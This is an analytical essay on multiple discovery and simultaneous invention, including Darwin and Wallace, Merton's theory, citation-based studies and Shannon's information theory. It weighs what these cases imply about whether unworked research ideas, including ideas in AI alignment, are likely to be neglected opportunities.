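# Multiple discovery and simultaneous invention as evidence about research efficiency

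## What multiple discovery is and what it might show

Multiple discovery, or simultaneous invention, happens when two or more people reach the same result without learning it from one another. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. Such cases look like evidence about how thoroughly a research community searches. If people often reach the same idea independently, perhaps good ideas are found quickly, and a newcomer who thinks of something nobody is working on should be suspicious of it. It is harder to tell whether the evidence supports that suspicion than the famous examples suggest.

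### Darwin and Wallace

In June 1858 Charles Darwin received an essay that Alfred Russel Wallace, a younger naturalist, had written that February on the island of Ternate in the Malay Archipelago. In the essay, Wallace explained that species change because individuals vary, more are born than can survive, and those whose variations suit their surroundings leave more offspring. Darwin had held the same theory, natural selection, for well over a decade without publishing it.

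In *To Charles Lyell*, a letter dated 18 June, Darwin told his friend the geologist that he had never seen "a more striking coincidence". Darwin thought Wallace could not have written a better short abstract even with Darwin's 1842 manuscript sketch in front of him. A week later, in a second letter *To Charles Lyell*, Darwin added that an essay he had copied out in 1844 contained everything in Wallace's paper, at greater length, and that the botanist Joseph Hooker had read it about a dozen years earlier.

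Lyell and Hooker settled the matter by presenting Darwin's and Wallace's work together. With their letter, *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*, they sent extracts from Darwin's essay, an abstract of a letter he had written in 1857, and Wallace's paper. They wrote that the two naturalists had conceived the theory "independently and unknown to one another". The society heard the papers on 1 July 1858.

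Darwin and Wallace made their discovery independently, but they corresponded, and Wallace knew that Darwin was preparing a large work on species and varieties. In January 1858 Wallace was still guessing at its conclusion. He told a friend, in a letter quoted by the editors of Darwin's correspondence, that Darwin "may save me the trouble of writing more on my hypothesis". Co-discoverers have often read the same books and worked on the same open problem, and sometimes they have the same acquaintances, so "independent" means only that neither got the result itself from the other. Darwin told Lyell that his book would keep its value despite the duplication, because all the labour lay in applying the theory.

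### The vocabulary

A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently. The sociologist Merton (1963) used the word as shorthand in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, where he remarked that observers had been noticing such cases for at least a century and a half. A *singleton* is a discovery with only one known finder. Others may have made it too, as a small change to the Darwin story shows.

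Suppose Darwin had published his essay in 1844. Wallace would quite likely have read it and turned to something else, and historians would now credit natural selection to one man. It would then be a *forestalled multiple*, a discovery that others would have made if the first finder's publication had not stopped them. According to the historian Brooke, Merton believed that singletons in general are of this kind. But a forestalled multiple and a discovery that nobody else would have made both leave one name on one paper. A contributor to *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, points out that a singleton is hard to verify unless the discovery was neglected for a long time afterwards.

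Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance attracted little notice until several other scientists found them again decades later. This was a *rediscovery*, an independent finding made after the first was already public, usually because people had overlooked or forgotten it. Merton compared the first announcement to a signal lost in the noise of a large information system, so that somebody has to send it again. He also used the example of the physicist Henry Cavendish, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and later scientists made them independently. Where he had never published, they could not have overlooked his work. His unpublished results are therefore cleaner evidence that other people could find the same things than Mendel's case, which is partly evidence of how badly scientists read one another.

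Researchers say they have been *scooped* when another group publishes the same result first. In his research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Clancy notes that Darwin called this being "forestalled" and that Hagstrom's 1966 survey asked academics whether they had been "anticipated".

Two further terms bring in time. The *discovery rate*, written λ, is the chance per year that someone finds and publishes a given idea that is still unpublished. If λ stays constant, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after t years is

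(1 − λ)^t

With a hypothetical λ of 0.5, that chance falls to one in eight within three years, while with a λ of 0.01 it is still 82 percent after twenty years. Most of the disagreement about research efficiency is about which value of λ is closer to the truth, and for which ideas.

The *disclosure window* is the time between starting on an idea and making it public, during which others can work on it unaware. Darwin's ran for at least sixteen years, from the sketch of 1842 to the meeting of 1858. The length of the window has a large effect on whether a discovery becomes a multiple. Suppose, for illustration, that λ for natural selection was 0.05 per year. Over sixteen years, the chance that somebody else would publish it is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56 percent. Had Darwin gone from first sketch to print in a single year, the chance would have been 5 percent, even though the idea was just as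 easy to find. A count of multiples therefore depends on how long scientists take to make their work public as well as on how many are searching, so estimating the number of searchers from the count requires knowing the window. Clancy makes this conversion, turning how often scientists are scooped into a yearly rate.

### From multiples to efficient research

The argument from multiples to a verdict on unworked ideas has four steps:

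1. Several people often find the same good idea at about the same time.
2. So enough people are searching, and searching well enough, to find such ideas.
3. So a good idea seldom stays unfound for long.
4. So an idea nobody is working on is probably bad, already tried, or about to be published.

Similar reasoning applies to financial markets. Investors compete to buy underpriced shares, so a share that looks obviously underpriced probably isn't. A research community is efficient in the same sense if its members take up good ideas about as quickly as investors buy underpriced shares.

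The first step is the claim that multiple discovery happens often, which can only be judged against the total number of ideas. Lists of famous multiples do not supply that total. Clancy observes that the compilers never tried to survey all ideas, so the lists establish only that several people *can* have the same idea.

The second step is to reason backwards from the successes to everyone who searched. Merton was more careful here than his reputation for believing that discoveries are inevitable would suggest. He wrote that historians reviewing a multiple ordinarily know only about the scientists who succeeded, not how many others worked on the problem and failed. A triple discovery would be recorded the same way whether five people had tried or five thousand, but only in the first case would it mean that almost anyone competent could solve the problem.

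Merton had a practical reason to care about multiple discovery. Funders in his day wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication", which they could do by giving only one grant for each problem. He replied that this might remove the redundancy that made solutions likely. If too few people work on a problem, a discovery that had looked certain may not be made, at least for a while. On this account, discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly worked out.

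Step three is the largest inference, from ideas that people did find to good ideas in general. If the discovery rate λ is high for some ideas, the reasoning goes, we should expect it to be high for nearly all of them. Wallace's essay is decent evidence that natural selection was within reach in 1858, but much weaker evidence about an equally good idea that nobody had thought to look for.

Another step in the argument goes from the state of a field to why an idea in it is *unworked*, meaning that a search finds no public work on it. Public work is a poor guide to what people are doing. A naturalist who searched the journals in 1850 would have found no sign of Darwin's theory, although Darwin had written a full essay on it and Hooker had read it. The three explanations in step four also call for different responses. A bad idea is best dropped. If somebody has tried the idea and failed, it makes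 sense to ask them what went wrong. If somebody is about to publish, it makes sense to contact them or choose another project.

Step four could be true even if the other three were false. Most new ideas in any field are bad, so a randomly chosen idea that nobody has worked on is probably bad too, even if researchers haven't searched hard. The argument from multiples is supposed to add a further reason for doubt that applies even to an idea that looks good after careful thought, and only this further reason depends on the evidence.

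### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument's appeal comes from confusing the share of discoveries that were made more than once with the share of findable ideas that anyone has found. The first describes only ideas that reached the literature, while a researcher with an unworked idea needs to know the second.

The frequency of multiples can be a poor guide to how many of the available good ideas a field finds. Imagine two fields, each with 1,000 good ideas within reach of current methods. In the first, everybody works on the same 100 famous problems and solves them all. Sixty of the solutions have two or more independent finders, so 60 percent of the field's discoveries are multiples, but 900 good ideas remain untouched. In the second field, people spread out, publish quickly and read each other's work. They find 900 of the 1,000 ideas, and only 18 of those, or 2 percent,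 have a second finder. Someone who judged efficiency by the frequency of multiples would rank the first field higher, even though the second found nine times as many good ideas.

Lists of multiples are direct evidence only of the share of discoveries that were made more than once. They can't show what share of findable ideas has been found, because they leave out the ideas nobody has found. Estimating the second share from the first requires an assumption about how searchers distribute themselves. If every findable idea drew the same amount of attention, and if finders never heard of each other's results in time to stop, frequent duplication would be a sign of thorough coverage. Neither condition is very realistic. Scientists crowd around problems that look important, and they generally drop a project when they see the answer in print.

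For the same reason, finding few multiples in a field doesn't prove that it is full of neglected opportunities. Its disclosure windows might instead be so short that other researchers see the first paper and stop before they finish.

### Why alignment researchers ask

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This is hard because developers train these systems to do well on some measurable target, and a system can learn to hit the target in ways that nobody wanted. An alignment researcher has to choose among many possible research directions, including some that nobody else seems to be pursuing. Such a direction could be an opening that others have missed or a dead end that they quietly abandoned, and finding out which could take a year.

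The opening post of *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* argues that if someone else would have made a discovery shortly afterwards anyway, its finder did not change very much. On this view, a researcher who wants to make a difference should take singular discoveries as a model and leave multiples to those who study the predictable part of history. This advice is useful only if there are a number of singular discoveries and a researcher can recognise the opportunity to make one beforehand.

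Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, describes an agenda to find good but overlooked alignment ideas and build prototypes of them. It estimates the effort at 15 full-time staff and names several people along with the company AE Studio. The plan makes sense if step three fails in alignment at least some of the time. If step three holds, they will mostly find ideas that other people had good reason to leave alone.

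There are three main positions on what multiples show. The first, which Merton did most to develop, is that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. The second is that for many discoveries nobody else was close, and without the person who made them they would have come much later. The third, which Clancy defends, is that how inevitable a discovery is depends on its *prospective importance*, meaning how valuable the idea looks before anyone has worked it out. Ideas that look important in advance attract many researchers and get found, while those whose importance shows only afterwards may go untried for decades.

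## The case that discoveries are inevitable

In *The Superorganic*, the anthropologist Kroeber (1917) imagined that both discoverers of natural selection had died before publishing it. In his scenario, Wallace died at sea among the Malay islands, and Darwin kept his theory to himself for a few more years until a sudden illness killed him. Kroeber could not believe that biologists would then have gone on without a mechanism for evolution. He reasoned that if Wallace was so close behind Darwin, others must have been close behind Wallace, and they would have done the work "immediately, as history reckons time".

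### Ingredients and needs

Kroeber thought that any large population produces able people at about the same rate, so ability can't explain why one age makes discoveries that another doesn't. Between 550 and 450 BC, the achievements of Athens changed far more than the heredity of the Athenians could have. He concluded that the difference lay in culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and questions that people inherit. He thought a hundred Aristotles in caves would have advanced science less than a dozen dull researchers of his own day. He doubted that Beethoven, born in Newton's place, would have worked out calculus, because talents differ in kind, but he thought that every age has enough talent of each kind.

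On this view, timing decides almost everything. If Darwin had been born fifty years later, Wallace would have beaten him to the theory. If he had been born fifty years earlier, he would have missed the idea, dismissed it, or published it and been ignored. Kroeber's example of an ignored discovery was Mendel's, published in 1865 and rediscovered by three people within weeks of each other in 1900. Kroeber was sure that without those three, six others would have rediscovered it within a year. He wrote that Mendelian heredity was discovered in 1900 "because it could have been discovered only then". Taken literally this is wrong, since Mendel had discovered it 35 years before. Kroeber can only mean that biologists weren't ready to take it up earlier, which is a claim about when ideas catch on, not about when somebody first has them.

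Kroeber called the history of invention "one endless chain of parallel instances" and listed about a dozen, including the liquefaction of oxygen, which Louis Cailletet and Raoul Pictet achieved in the same month of 1877. Five years after his essay, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, including sunspots, which had four discoverers in 1611, the typewriter and the trolley car. According to AcaWiki's short summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know it in advance.

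On this view, once there were boats, steam engines, and people who wanted to travel upstream without waiting for the wind, somebody was very likely to put an engine in a boat. Need alone is not enough. Parents have always wanted their babies to live, but for most of history they lacked the medicine to save them. Merton's work on navigation, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes, makes a similar point. Sailors urgently needed a way to find their longitude, and this led scientists to study the moon's motion. But Newton could not treat the problem as he did until he had developed his own mechanics, and even then inaccurate observations held him back. Each new invention also becomes an ingredient for later ones, so the number of possible combinations grows and invention speeds up.

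Some of the 148 cases support the argument better than others. Ogburn and Thomas credited one theorem about hexagons to Blaise Pascal in 1639, Colin Maclaurin around 1720 and Friedrich Bessel in 1820. A result that takes eighty years to reappear, and then another hundred, may be inevitable in some sense, but a researcher who had just thought of it would not need to worry that someone else was about to find it too.

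It is also unclear which conditions lead people to the same discovery. Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, points out that people have used simultaneous discovery to support two different explanations. One is that enough data make the next step irresistible, as perhaps happened in 1874 when Joseph Le Bel and Jacobus van 't Hoff both worked out that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The other is social. Darwin and Wallace both grew up in a Britain full of industrial competition, and at a critical moment both remembered Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population grows faster than the food supply. If the social explanation is right, two people may reach the same idea because they have lived in the same society and read the same book, and researchers with a different background might have missed it.

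### Merton's argument

Merton turned the lists into a theory that could also explain the discoveries missing from them. He and his colleague Elinor Barber closely studied 264 multiples. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that singletons were the "residual cases, requiring special explanation", whereas historians had treated multiples as curious coincidences. He explained singletons as forestalled multiples.

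Nobody can observe a discovery that didn't happen, so Merton looked at how scientists behave. They keep their early work secret, publish too soon to establish a claim, and fight over who was first. Merton found that followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon had complained in the 1820s that the thought of a competitor's work haunted men of science and made them work in haste and isolation. This behaviour would be strange if most discoveries had only one possible finder. Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

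Sigmund Freud is one of Merton's best examples. In 1884 he told his fiancée that he was trying cocaine as a treatment and that any number of others might already be experimenting with it. He broke off the work to visit her, and when he came back he found that his friend Carl Koller had made the decisive experiments on cocaine as a local anaesthetic. A decade later, Freud persuaded his collaborator Josef Breuer to publish their work on hysteria early, because the French psychologist Pierre Janet had begun to anticipate some of it. Yet Freud also looked back fondly on years of "splendid isolation", when he could put off publishing as long as he liked because he had no priority to defend. His haste seems to have depended on how much competition he expected, as Merton's argument requires, but he expected almost none for some of his most original work.

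Scientists' haste is weaker evidence of how often rivals exist, because a scientist who could lose the credit for ten years of work has good reason to hurry even if there is only a small chance that someone else is close.

Quarrels over priority are harder still to interpret. In Merton and Barber's sample, scientists fought over 92 percent of the multiples from before 1700, 72 percent of those from the eighteenth century, and 33 percent of those from the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that the share fell because scientists were getting used to the idea that others would make the same discoveries. That may be right, but if both quarrels and a decline in quarrels count as signs that scientists expect rivals, we can't learn much from how often they quarrel about how many rivals they had.

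A historian's count of multiples will also be too low, because researchers who learn they have been beaten often drop the work. A 1958 editorial in *Science*, which Merton quotes, described the distress of a researcher "just about to ship off a manuscript" who finds that somebody else has already done the work. The United States had set up an information exchange partly to prevent this. Such a researcher may never publish, and others will have given up much earlier, so in both cases the discovery is recorded as a singleton.

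Counts of multiples can also be too high, because some apparent multiples are a single discovery that someone later saw, forgot and took for their own. Allen Wallis and Harry Roberts numbered each table in their textbook by the page it appeared on, then learned that a 1932 handbook used the same system. Wallis replied that he was almost certain he owned the handbook, and that he might have once looked at it, noticed the system and forgotten. Merton used the word *cryptomnesia* for mistaking a half-remembered idea for a new one.

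Merton thought great scientists mattered even if their discoveries were inevitable. He defined a scientific genius as someone who makes discoveries that a considerable number of lesser scientists would eventually have made between them. His evidence was that acknowledged geniuses took part in many multiples, so other people evidently could make at least some of their discoveries. His definition is a sensible compromise between the view that genius explains everything and the view that it explains nothing, but it leaves open how long the lesser scientists would have needed.

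Merton's last piece of evidence was that his own theory was itself a multiple discovery. He listed people who had noticed such discoveries and seen what they implied, including the historian Macaulay, Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and the Bolshevik Nikolai Bukharin, and he traced some of the main ideas back to Francis Bacon, about 350 years earlier. But the idea had long been in print by the time most of these people wrote, so many of their findings were rediscoveries. They show that the idea comes easily to people who look at the history of science, and that people who have it don't read their predecessors. Merton himself complained that the theory had hardly advanced in all that time.

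### Could anything refute it?

It is hard to see what kind of discovery would count against the theory of multiples. The theory predicts discoveries made by two people, and when only one person makes a discovery, its defenders can say that publication stopped others from making it too.

They can reasonably reply that publication prevents rediscovery only by people who hear of it. The theory therefore predicts that other scientists will fairly soon rediscover results that went unpublished or unread, as they did with much of Cavendish's unpublished work. If many competent people work on a problem for decades without finding a solution that already sits unread in a library, that is strong evidence against the theory.

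Mendel's laws come close to such a case, since they went unrecognized for 35 years. Kroeber answered that the world had not been ready. But if the only sign of readiness is the discovery itself, no delay can count against the theory, and it becomes uninformative. Merton's conditions are better because a historian can at least try to establish, without looking at the outcome, what tools existed and who was working on a problem. However, he never said how many investigators were enough.

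The theory would be easier to test if its defenders said how soon someone else would have made a given discovery. A claim that someone else would have found an idea within five years can turn out to be false, unlike a claim that someone would have found it eventually. Suppose an idea has a discovery rate λ of 0.02, meaning a 2 percent chance of being found each year. It has a 98 percent chance of being found within 200 years, which most people would call inevitable, but also about a 55 percent chance (0.98^30) of remaining unfound for thirty years, which is most of a working life. Kroeber's "immediately" implies a far higher λ than Merton's "eventually", and the historical cases don't show which is typical.

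### The missing denominator

Merton's 264 cases of multiple discovery can't show how common multiples are without a count of all discoveries. They would be 88 percent of the total if science had made 300 discoveries, but fewer than one in a thousand if it had made 300,000. Clancy's complaint that the compilers never surveyed all ideas applies to every list of this kind.

Part of Kroeber's argument doesn't depend on the total number of discoveries. He was arguing against people who explained discoveries by the rare gifts of one person, and Leibniz's invention of calculus is enough to refute the claim that only Newton could have invented it. The total matters for the broader claim that someone else would have made most or all discoveries if the original discoverer hadn't.

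A defender of Merton can also correctly point out that even a complete count of duplicates would understate how many discoveries had a second potential finder, because it leaves out everyone who stopped before finishing. But this doesn't tell us how large the error is. If 3 percent of discoveries have two known finders, the share with a second potential finder could be 5 percent or 95 percent.

Some researchers have started from a full set of ideas and counted how many had more than one source. Clancy describes a study by Painter and coauthors that found 3,488 keywords that were new to a body of scientific papers and appeared again in at least one later year. For 197 of these keywords, or 5.6 percent, more than one paper introduced it in the same year. Clancy thinks the share introduced independently is closer to 2 or 3 percent, since some of those papers may have had the same author. But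 two people who find the same thing independently will often give it different names, and a count of keywords would miss those cases.

### Forty million papers

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) is the largest attempt to support Merton with a full dataset. The study began with over 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020 and used citation patterns to look for multiple discoveries.

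Their tool is the *disruption index*, which compares how often later papers cite a paper with how often they cite the older work it was built on. Take any paper and sort the later papers into three groups. N_i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both, and N_k is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

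Suppose 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the new paper and the older work, and 100 cite only the older work. Then D is (80 − 20) / 200, or 0.3. If 1,000 papers instead of 100 cited only the older work, D would be about 0.05. A high score means readers went to the new paper and stopped going back to its sources. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.88, but most papers score close to zero.

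Li and colleagues argue that a paper's main competitor is its most-cited reference, because that one reference typically has about 40 percent of all the citations that the references receive. The total is then about 2.5 times the citations of the top reference, and the formula becomes roughly

D ≈ d / (1 + 2.5r)

Here d is (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j), which measures how much the paper's readers ignore its references. The top reference's citation count divided by the paper's is r. If d is 0.5, the paper needs about 1.7 times as many citations as its top reference to reach a D of 0.2. Li and colleagues call this *displacement* and compare it to light bulbs replacing candles.

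They then selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and grouped those that had displaced the same most-cited reference. They count each group of "sibling" papers as a multiple discovery. Group sizes have a long tail, which doesn't fit Merton's mathematical model, but Li and colleagues conclude that he was right on the main point, that breakthroughs come in multiples.

They give no overall figure for the share of the 12,564 papers that have a sibling. They report that a language model, Llama 3.1, identified 624 multiples in the same database. If each multiple contains at least two of the selected papers, at least about a tenth of the selection has a sibling. A large majority could still be singletons.

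More depends on whether two papers that displace the same reference have made the same discovery. As evidence that they have, Li and colleagues show that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same field 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent if fields were assigned at random. But scientists mostly cite work in their own field, so ordinary papers would far exceed the random figure too. The test also compares each paper with the one it displaced, not with the other paper that is supposed to be equivalent to it.

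Two papers can displace the same earlier work without making the same discovery, just as gas lamps and electric bulbs both replaced candles but are different inventions. The paper that introduced simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions to complicated problems, has as its top reference a 1953 paper on simulating the behaviour of atoms. Another paper might apply the 1953 method to statistics and displace the 1953 paper there. The two later papers would count as siblings even though neither solved the other's problem. The definition also doesn't require siblings to appear at about the same time, or their authors to be unaware of each other.

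Li and colleagues discuss two cases in detail. In the first, Watson and Crick's paper displaced a 1953 paper by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, who had wrongly proposed that DNA was a triple helix. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling rejected the triple helix in the same year and, in Li and colleagues' account, proposed the double helix independently. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model, so they were not working independently of her, although the two papers reach compatible conclusions. Citations can't reveal this because they record only what authors acknowledged in print.

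The second case is stronger. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of formal proof. Working independently, they showed within months of each other that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in formal logic. Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus, while Turing imagined a simple machine. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li and colleagues describe Turing as having displaced Church with a quite different conceptual approach. Whether this is one discovery or two depends on whether one counts the theorem or the machine, and similar disputes come up with nearly every list of multiples.

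Both cases were also famous before anyone looked at their citations, so they show only that some well-known near-duplicates share a reference. Someone would have to read a random sample of papers that share a reference to show that such papers are usually duplicates.

The selection also leaves out a good deal. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, scores only 0.03. The experiment that confirmed Einstein and Bose's prediction of a new state of matter won a Nobel Prize, but it scores slightly below zero because it strengthened the older theory instead of replacing it. Any conclusion drawn from the siblings about breakthroughs that push their predecessors aside does not directly apply to discoveries like these.

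Li and colleagues' results probably show that important problems attract more than one good successor to the same earlier work. They write that Franklin's and Church's frameworks could have won and science would still have advanced. This is good evidence for Kroeber's belief that progress on a problem rarely depends on one person. It is weaker evidence that a second person would have had the same idea, since that person might have solved the problem differently. Li and colleagues also hold that funding and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, but not whether they do. Merton's warning against cutting duplicate grants suggests that he was less sure of this.

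## The case that many discoveries had no second finder

In *Leading The Parade* (2024), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that fame is a poor guide to whether anyone else was close to a discovery. He compares most famous scientists to the person who walks at the front of a marching band waving a baton. If that person turned down a side street, he supposes, the band would hesitate briefly and then carry on along the planned route. Newton and Leibniz, for example, are among the most famous mathematicians in history, but without one of them, the world would still have had calculus from the other.

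Wentworth agrees with Merton that most major discoveries would have come fairly soon without the people who made them. But Merton regarded singletons as forestalled multiples, while Wentworth thinks that in a minority of cases nobody else was close to making the discovery. He bases these proportions on his own reading of history, and has never seen anyone estimate, for a long list of discoveries, whether each would otherwise have come months, years or decades later.

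Some discoveries with two finders may also belong to this minority. Wentworth infers from Newton and Leibniz that other people were probably close to discovering calculus, much as Kroeber assumed that others were close behind Wallace. But a second finder shows only that the discovery didn't depend on the first. We would also expect two finders if only a handful of people in Europe had the skill and the interest. If there were five such people, there would have been three without Newton and Leibniz, and calculus might have come much later.

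### The transistor and information theory

Wentworth's favourite contrast is between two achievements of the late 1940s at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. One is the transistor, a small device that amplifies electrical signals. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first by pressing two closely spaced gold contacts onto a slab of germanium, and demonstrated it to their managers on 23 December 1947. The Bell Labs group had worried that researchers elsewhere, such as those at Purdue University, would invent it first. Within a few months their colleague William Shockley, unhappy at having missed the invention, had worked out a different design. Wentworth considers all this almost equivalent to a simultaneous discovery.

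The transistor did have a second finder outside Bell Labs. According to the Computer History Museum's *1948*, the German physicist Herbert Mataré had noticed while working on radar during the war that when two contacts on germanium were within a tenth of a millimetre of each other, the voltage on one could influence the current through the other. He and Heinrich Welker pursued the effect in Paris, and by June 1948 they had a device that amplified reliably. Bell Labs announced its own at about the same time. Riordan (2005) writes in *How Europe Missed The Transistor* that the transistor was conceived "not just once, but twice". Without Bell Labs, the world would have had a crude transistor about six months later.

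Wentworth's other case is information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Engineers had generally assumed that different kinds of signal needed different equipment. Shannon showed that one unit, the bit, measures the information in any message, and that every channel has a capacity in bits per second. If the sender stays below that capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender wants, even on a noisy channel.

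Wentworth knows of nobody who discovered information theory at the same time as Shannon. The main earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, was about twenty years old, and he thinks nobody had made much progress on the core ideas since. He also sees no new demand, data or instrument that could explain why the theory appeared in 1948 and not in 1930. He concludes that without Shannon, the discovery would probably have taken decades.

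A gap of twenty years is weaker evidence than it seems. If the discovery rate λ had been 0.2 per year, the chance of twenty years without a discovery would have been about 1 percent, so we can nearly rule out that rate. But if λ had been 0.1, the average wait for another finder would have been only about ten years, and about 12 percent of such ideas would still have gone unfound for twenty years by chance. Those are the ideas that anyone searching history for long gaps will find.

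### How close others came to Shannon

In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, the discussion that Wentworth started in search of singletons, one contributor suspects that Shannon's field was ready for his theory. Perhaps news travelled so fast that rivals close behind him never got a chance to publish. In Shannon's case, several rivals did publish, at least on part of the theory. Communications engineers know him best for this formula:

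C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

C is the capacity of a channel in bits per second, W is its bandwidth (the range of frequencies it carries), P is the signal power and N is the noise power. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times as powerful as the noise could carry about 30,000 bits per second.

Rioul and Magossi's *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule* (2014) describes six other people who arrived at Shannon's formula or a similar one in 1948. William Tuller, a student at MIT, reasoned that a receiver can't tell two signal levels apart if they differ by less than the noise. A signal of strength S in noise of strength N therefore has about 1 + S/N usable levels, and the information in each pulse is the logarithm of that number. Tuller had just finished the basic work when he heard of Shannon's in the spring of 1946. The French engineer André Clavier spoke about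 a similar result at the same New York meeting as Shannon in late 1947, yet neither cited the other. The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closest to Shannon, also using probability and entropy, but he didn't tie his definition of information to any particular communication problem.

Another ingredient was the sampling principle, that regularly spaced measurements are enough to reconstruct a signal of limited bandwidth. Ferreira and Higgins (2023), in *The Establishment of Sampling as a Scientific Principle*, name five engineers, including Shannon, who contributed to it almost independently of one another between 1928 and 1949.

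Whether Shannon had a second finder therefore depends on which of his results we mean. Lundheim, in *On Shannon and “Shannon’s formula”*, concludes that the formula was an idea whose time had come, but that the general theory was well ahead of its time. This seems right, because Tuller and the others estimated how many signal levels a receiver could distinguish, but none of them proved the theory's central result, that codes exist which make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity.

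Still, the rivals' work weakens Wentworth's argument that nothing relevant had changed since the 1920s. Tuller and Clavier both assumed that engineers would send signals by pulse-code modulation, which turns speech into digits and had not been invented when Hartley wrote. Researchers were also starting to notice the problem of noise. Thornton Fry, who led a group of mathematicians at Bell Labs, recalled telling Shannon that Nyquist's and Hartley's work was deficient because it ignored noise. With this many people working on the limits of noisy channels, it is hard to be confident that the general theory would have taken decades to appear without Shannon, although nobody else seems to have been about to publish it.

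### What would show that nobody was close

Wentworth offered three other tentative singletons, but the evidence for two of them is uncertain. He suggested Einstein's special relativity because, as he remembered it, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had had the mathematics for twenty years without understanding what it meant. The gap was shorter. Einstein knew Lorentz's work of 1895, but Lorentz and Poincaré were still developing the mathematics in the years just before 1905, and Einstein later wrote that the theory had been "ripe for discovery in 1905".

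Wentworth's reason in the case of penicillin was that people had noted the antibiotic effects of mould thirty years earlier, but nobody had investigated it as a medicine. In *Leading The Parade*, however, he treats an ignored earlier discovery as a sign that the later one would have happened anyway. Both readings are defensible, because scientists found the effect more than once but for thirty years nobody tried to make a drug from it.

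The contributor who doubted the Shannon case also proposed some evidence that might be convincing:

- Everyone in a small research community says that none of them was close. This is fairly weak, because they may be being gracious, and they can't know what their students would have found a year later.
- A result goes missing, and when it turns up decades later experts immediately recognise it as a major advance. The contributor imagines somebody in 1950 finding Fermat's own proof of his last theorem in an attic.
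- A donor puts a billion dollars into a subject that has languished for decades, and major advances follow. The donor might have known that the field was about to succeed, but it seems more likely that the money made the difference.

The lost result is the best of these, provided that other people were looking for it. If nobody was, the lack of a second finder is weak evidence of how hard the idea was to find. It can still be true that nobody else would have made the discovery, since an idea can go unfound through lack of interest as well as difficulty.

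Mendel's laws were nearly a lost result of this kind. Plant breeders had good reasons to want to understand inheritance, and Mendel's method needed only pea plants, patience and counting. Yet nobody else is known to have worked out the laws for 35 years, so for that period his discovery looks like a singleton.

But then three people reported the same laws within weeks of each other. A constant λ can't easily explain both facts. If λ had been 0.03 throughout, the chance of 35 years without a second finder would have been about one in three, but three finders in one spring would have been extraordinarily unlikely. Something must have raised λ towards the end of the century. One candidate is biologists' progress since Mendel's day in watching chromosomes during cell division. Historians also disagree about how much the three had worked out before they read Mendel, so the three may not count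 as fully independent finders.

Mendel's case therefore supports both sides. It shows that one person can be decades ahead of everyone else, which is hard to explain under Merton's theory, but also that being so far ahead may change very little. As the contributor points out, Mendel got the credit, but genetics began when others rediscovered his laws, and it would probably have begun at about the same time without his experiments.

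### Papers that waited decades

Mendel's paper is an extreme example of what citation researchers call a *sleeping beauty*, a paper that attracts little attention for years and then suddenly becomes influential. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22 million natural and social science papers spanning more than a century.

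They gave each paper a score, the *beauty coefficient* B. To calculate it, draw a straight line from the number of citations the paper received in its first year to the number in its best year. For each year t up to the best one, take the height of the line, ℓ_t, and subtract the actual citations, c_t. Divide by c_t, or by 1 if there were no citations, and add up the results:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

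A paper with no citations for ten years and then 50 in the next year would score 225. If it had gone uncited for twenty years before the same peak, it would score 475. A paper whose citations grew steadily would score zero.

Most papers have low scores, but no gap in the distribution separates sleeping beauties from normal papers, and Ke and colleagues conclude that late recognition isn't exceptional. Many of the high scorers became influential more than fifty years after publication, often in a different field. One of the top fifteen, a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, went largely unnoticed for over a century. Among physics papers, a 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics ranks near the top, so even a very famous author doesn't guarantee attention.

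Studies that count delayed recognition with fixed thresholds find few cases. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier estimate that 1.3 papers in 10,000 were neglected at first and highly cited later. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years will become a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand. If the lower rate held for all 22 million papers, about 2,900 would qualify, which is a tiny share of science but a large number of good ideas for researchers to have neglected after publication.

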